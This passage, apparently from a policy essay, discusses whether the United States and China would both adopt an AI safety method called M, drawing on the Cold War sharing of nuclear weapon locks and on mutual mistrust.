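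On the opposing view, M is unlike most arms limits because a country benefits from using it whatever its rival does. During the Cold War, American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks that prevented unauthorized use of US nuclear weapons. They judged that an accidental Soviet launch would be a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning would support publishing M. The United States would have to accept that M might also make Chinese products more useful, as human feedback did for chatbots.

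Self-interest would still not guarantee a shared mandate. A government that doubted M, or thought itself close to a decisive lead, might skip M to gain the extra three weeks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes deep mistrust between the two countries, even where experts see room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. An American assurance that M works would probably not persuade Beijing. Chinese researchers would need to test it on their own models, so the United States would have to publish the method and the evidence before asking China to require it.
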